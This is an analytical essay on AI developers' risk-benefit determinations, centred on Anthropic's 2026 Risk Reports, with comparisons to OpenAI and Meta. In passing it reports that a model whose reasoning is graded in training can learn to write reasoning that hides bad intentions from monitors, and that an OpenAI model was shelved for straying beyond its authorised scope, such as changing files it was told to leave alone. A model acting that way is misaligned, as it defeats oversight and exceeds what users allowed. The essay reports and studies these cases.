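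A safety standard still applies in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company might therefore withhold a model when its rivals are a year behind and release the same model when they are a month behind. Withholding a model prevents less harm when rivals are close, but the lapse also makes the policy least strict when competition is most intense.

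### A verdict of two sentences

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 was the first under the new rules. Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from each of the other threats as very low, though not always negligible. In a two-sentence determination, the company wrote that it believes the risks are low and that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because this work keeps it in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

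Most of those things depend on Anthropic staying at the frontier. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, for example by offering nonprofits discounts of 70–75% and providing research tools, which more than 10,000 scientists used in 28 days. It can also make safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy and for lawmakers to require. It thinks a company can do this only while competing. And it can inform the public and governments about AI, with more credibility because it runs some of the most capable models.

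Anthropic doesn't assign a value to any of this. It also leaves out most of what its customers gain, because it counts only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. That baseline is sensible, but Anthropic may be leaving out a real benefit, since even a seven-week lead could be worth billions of dollars to users, as we saw earlier.

The determination also covers the company's whole programme rather than any one model, so a model that does more harm than good can go unnoticed in a strong programme. Anthropic could claim the benefit of staying at the frontier for almost any strong model, so that benefit is little help in deciding which models are worth having.

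With no figure for the benefits, the verdict depends on the risks being low. Anthropic acknowledges that the benefits section may become more "load-bearing" if risks rise. But whether a risk is low enough depends on the size of both the benefits and the potential harm. In the earlier example of a model worth $6.1 billion and a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the break-even probability was about 1 in 16,000. Many people would call a 1 in 1,000 chance low, but at that risk the model's expected harm would be about 16 times its benefit.

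Anthropic cautions that its work may speed up other developers, partly by attracting investment to the industry. It says faster progress could increase the danger by leaving less time for safety research and regulation, or reduce it, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Anthropic doesn't say which effect is larger.

The effect of speeding up rivals is a big gap in the calculation. If staying at the frontier has a benefit of 10 and a direct risk of 2, and the effect of speeding up rivals is anywhere from −20 to +20, the net benefit could be anywhere from −12 to +28. Anthropic could reasonably believe that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks, but low direct risks aren't enough to show it.

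### What changed by August?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned AI on eight numbered claims and includes Claude's review of that case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low".

According to the AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filters were off for eleven months because the traffic was labeled for internal use, and the exchanges involved about 50,000 people. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally exposed some of its models' written reasoning to the process that grades them in training. A model can learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. An assessor who assumed that these safeguards worked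 as designed would set R too low.

The August report also gives some rough numbers. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic breaks down the risk of a new biological weapon far worse than covid into three steps:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A particular well-resourced group tries to develop one | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Somebody then uses or accidentally releases it within a decade | 5% to 20% |

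Multiplying the steps gives a chance per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with ten such groups. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release.

Anthropic doesn't convert these odds into expected damage, but we can. It says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as covid could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If we take $200 billion, one such event costs $20 trillion. Anthropic expects the new weapon to do at least ten times as much damage, or $200 trillion, so the expected damage is

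- at the high end: $200 trillion × 0.2% a year = $400 billion a year
- at the low end: $200 trillion × 0.0005% a year = $1 billion a year

The determination has to include only the part of this danger that Anthropic's models add. If they raised it by 1%, R for this threat would be between $10 million and $4 billion a year. That range is wide, but it would provide a figure that the benefits would have to exceed.

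The benefits still have no such figures, though the list of them has changed. thezvi reports that the list now includes Anthropic's cautious handling of its model Claude Mythos Preview, its limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its work on the character and welfare of its models. Anthropic again concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

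Several of these items are good conduct, which doesn't always produce a net benefit. If a company refuses to supply autonomous weapons, the world is no safer than if the company had never existed, unless the refusal changes what others do. Anthropic's support for safety laws is easier to count as a benefit, because a law can restrain its rivals too. An assessor could credit Anthropic with the rest only by showing that a less careful company would otherwise have taken its place.

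### Does anyone outside check the benefits?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed one part of the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of the standard tests were no longer informative because they had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

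Sixteen people is a small sample for an important claim. If 10% of the company's researchers disagreed with the rest, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. People who build a model may also share blind spots. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR's position as questioning the Risk Report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

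A review of the section on automated research can improve the estimate of R, but it doesn't test B. Anthropic's policy calls for external reviewers to comment on the report's evidence, reasoning, redactions and key claims. A reviewer could treat the risk-benefit determination as a key claim, but the policy doesn't list benefits as a subject. Reviewers must also have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, so an economist who could check the benefits wouldn't qualify without it.

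A full external review is required only when a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated AI research and omits information outsiders need to judge the risk. The Trust can request one at any time, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated AI research, external review will be required for any heavily redacted report on models that cross it.

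### Do OpenAI and Meta weigh benefits?

OpenAI mainly applies a safety standard that doesn't allow weaker safeguards for more beneficial models. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability can't be released until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

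Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August, explaining that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. This reason didn't require OpenAI to estimate how much users would lose by waiting.

Meta combines the two approaches. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in 2025, Meta records a model's anticipated benefits as well as its risks. But until safeguards bring the risk down, Meta withholds a model if its risk is "high" and stops developing it if the risk is "critical". Benefits can therefore influence a decision only when the risk is below the relevant threshold. Meta rates a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rating could be lower if a rival has a similar model.

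A safety standard is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate B, but it still involves some weighing. Somebody at OpenAI has to decide when safeguards are sufficient, and that decision probably depends partly on how valuable they think the model is. Anthropic's approach makes that judgement public, but a published determination with no figures gives an outsider little more to check than a standard does.

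### What do the models that developers held back tell us?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic planned to let defenders repair them before attackers had a comparable tool.

If the model would have raised American users' surplus by 10%, as in the earlier example, each month of restriction cost them up to $1.5 billion, or less if rivals' models were nearly as good. Anthropic did not publish such an estimate, but the restriction was worthwhile only if it prevented at least that much harm a month. This seems plausible for a skill that could disable hospitals or banks. However, open models have recently been only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, so the protection is temporary and helps only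 if defenders use the time.

The restriction was also imperfect. thezvi reports that a few contractors obtained a key giving them unrestricted access to the model. Anthropic reviewed the records of their conversations and considered the risk low.

Anthropic now counts this cautious release as a benefit, which could count the same prevented harm twice. Suppose a wide release would have caused harm of 30, and restricting the model prevents 25 of it. The restriction lowers the risk R from 30 to 5, so Anthropic can't also add 25 to the benefit B. Repairing a weakness adds to B only if attackers would have exploited it even if Mythos Preview had never existed, perhaps with a later model from another company.

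Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model like that might, for example, change files that its user had told it to leave alone.

OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so by shelving this model it lost only the benefit the new model would have added to Astra's. That benefit may well have been smaller than the added risk. The decision doesn't show that OpenAI compared benefits with risks, because applying a safety standard could easily have led to the same decision. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI acted out of caution or self-interest, since an unreliable product can be bad for business.

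Benefits and risks may be hardest to weigh for a model that a developer doesn't plan to sell. Anthropic's August report describes "Model 2", which Axios says the company uses heavily for programming and generating data but has no current plans to release. Keeping the model private prevents outsiders from misusing it through a public service, but leaves the risks of theft and of sabotage inside the company. thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and notes that Anthropic's protections aren't designed to stop hackers working for a national government.

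The public gets almost none of the ordinary benefits of such a model. To justify it, Anthropic would have to rely on indirect benefits, such as safety research or better products later, and subtract the harm of moving faster in a race. An observer quoted by Axios thinks Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first if it kept developing AI internally while other companies slowed down.

This case could become common. Axios reported in November that staff at AI companies doubt whether the strongest models can be released. If they are right, a pre-release assessment will come too late, because the main decision will be whether to build the model.

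### Can a company judge its own models?

thezvi can see both sides of Anthropic's cost-benefit argument, but says the company obviously can't be objective about it. Its chief executive approves the determination, and a negative verdict could end the business he runs. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to make such decisions.

A team's hopes can affect its assessment even when everyone is honest. Suppose honest experts could defend any benefit between 50 and 150 and any risk between 40 and 120. A team that hopes to release the model might choose 150 and 40, for a net benefit of +110, while a team that hopes not to might choose 50 and 120, for −70. If a company's determination contains no numbers, readers can't tell which end of the range it preferred.

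Anthropic also writes the rules it has to follow. It revised its risk thresholds three times between April and July 2026, and says it did so mainly to clarify them or to describe the real danger more accurately. After the July change, rapid automation of research doesn't count as crossing the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much as AI speeds it up. There are good arguments for this, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But thezvi expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

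Anthropic's stock market listing in November strengthened the objection, since public shareholders now also gain when the company sells more. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, condemned Anthropic in a statement for racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself, according to Techkoll. In a list reproduced by thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, points to its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

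Dario Amodei answered Calvin with his own list, which includes Anthropic's strict filters on biology questions, the delay of Mythos, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a lot. Amodei concedes that people could suggest ulterior motives for each.

Amodei's more general reply, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the risk of AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster, and concludes that the question is "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*".

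The same month, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the share price rose 8% to $99. However, one day's movement can have many causes.

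Amodei is right that developers can change R. But building a model safely is mostly a matter of safeguards, and good safeguards don't guarantee a net benefit. His reply is therefore a reason to trust careful companies over careless ones, without showing that a careful company's determination is correct.

He seems to accept that companies shouldn't have the last word. According to Mathur, his proposals for new laws include compulsory risk assessments before training, independent testing, and evaluators with the same access as employees. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. But Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

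Even the stronger version would let regulators judge a model's risks but not its benefits. A model within the risk limit could still do more harm than good, like Model B in the earlier example. To prevent that, the law would also have to assign someone other than the developer to estimate the benefits, and give them access to the necessary usage records and cost data.
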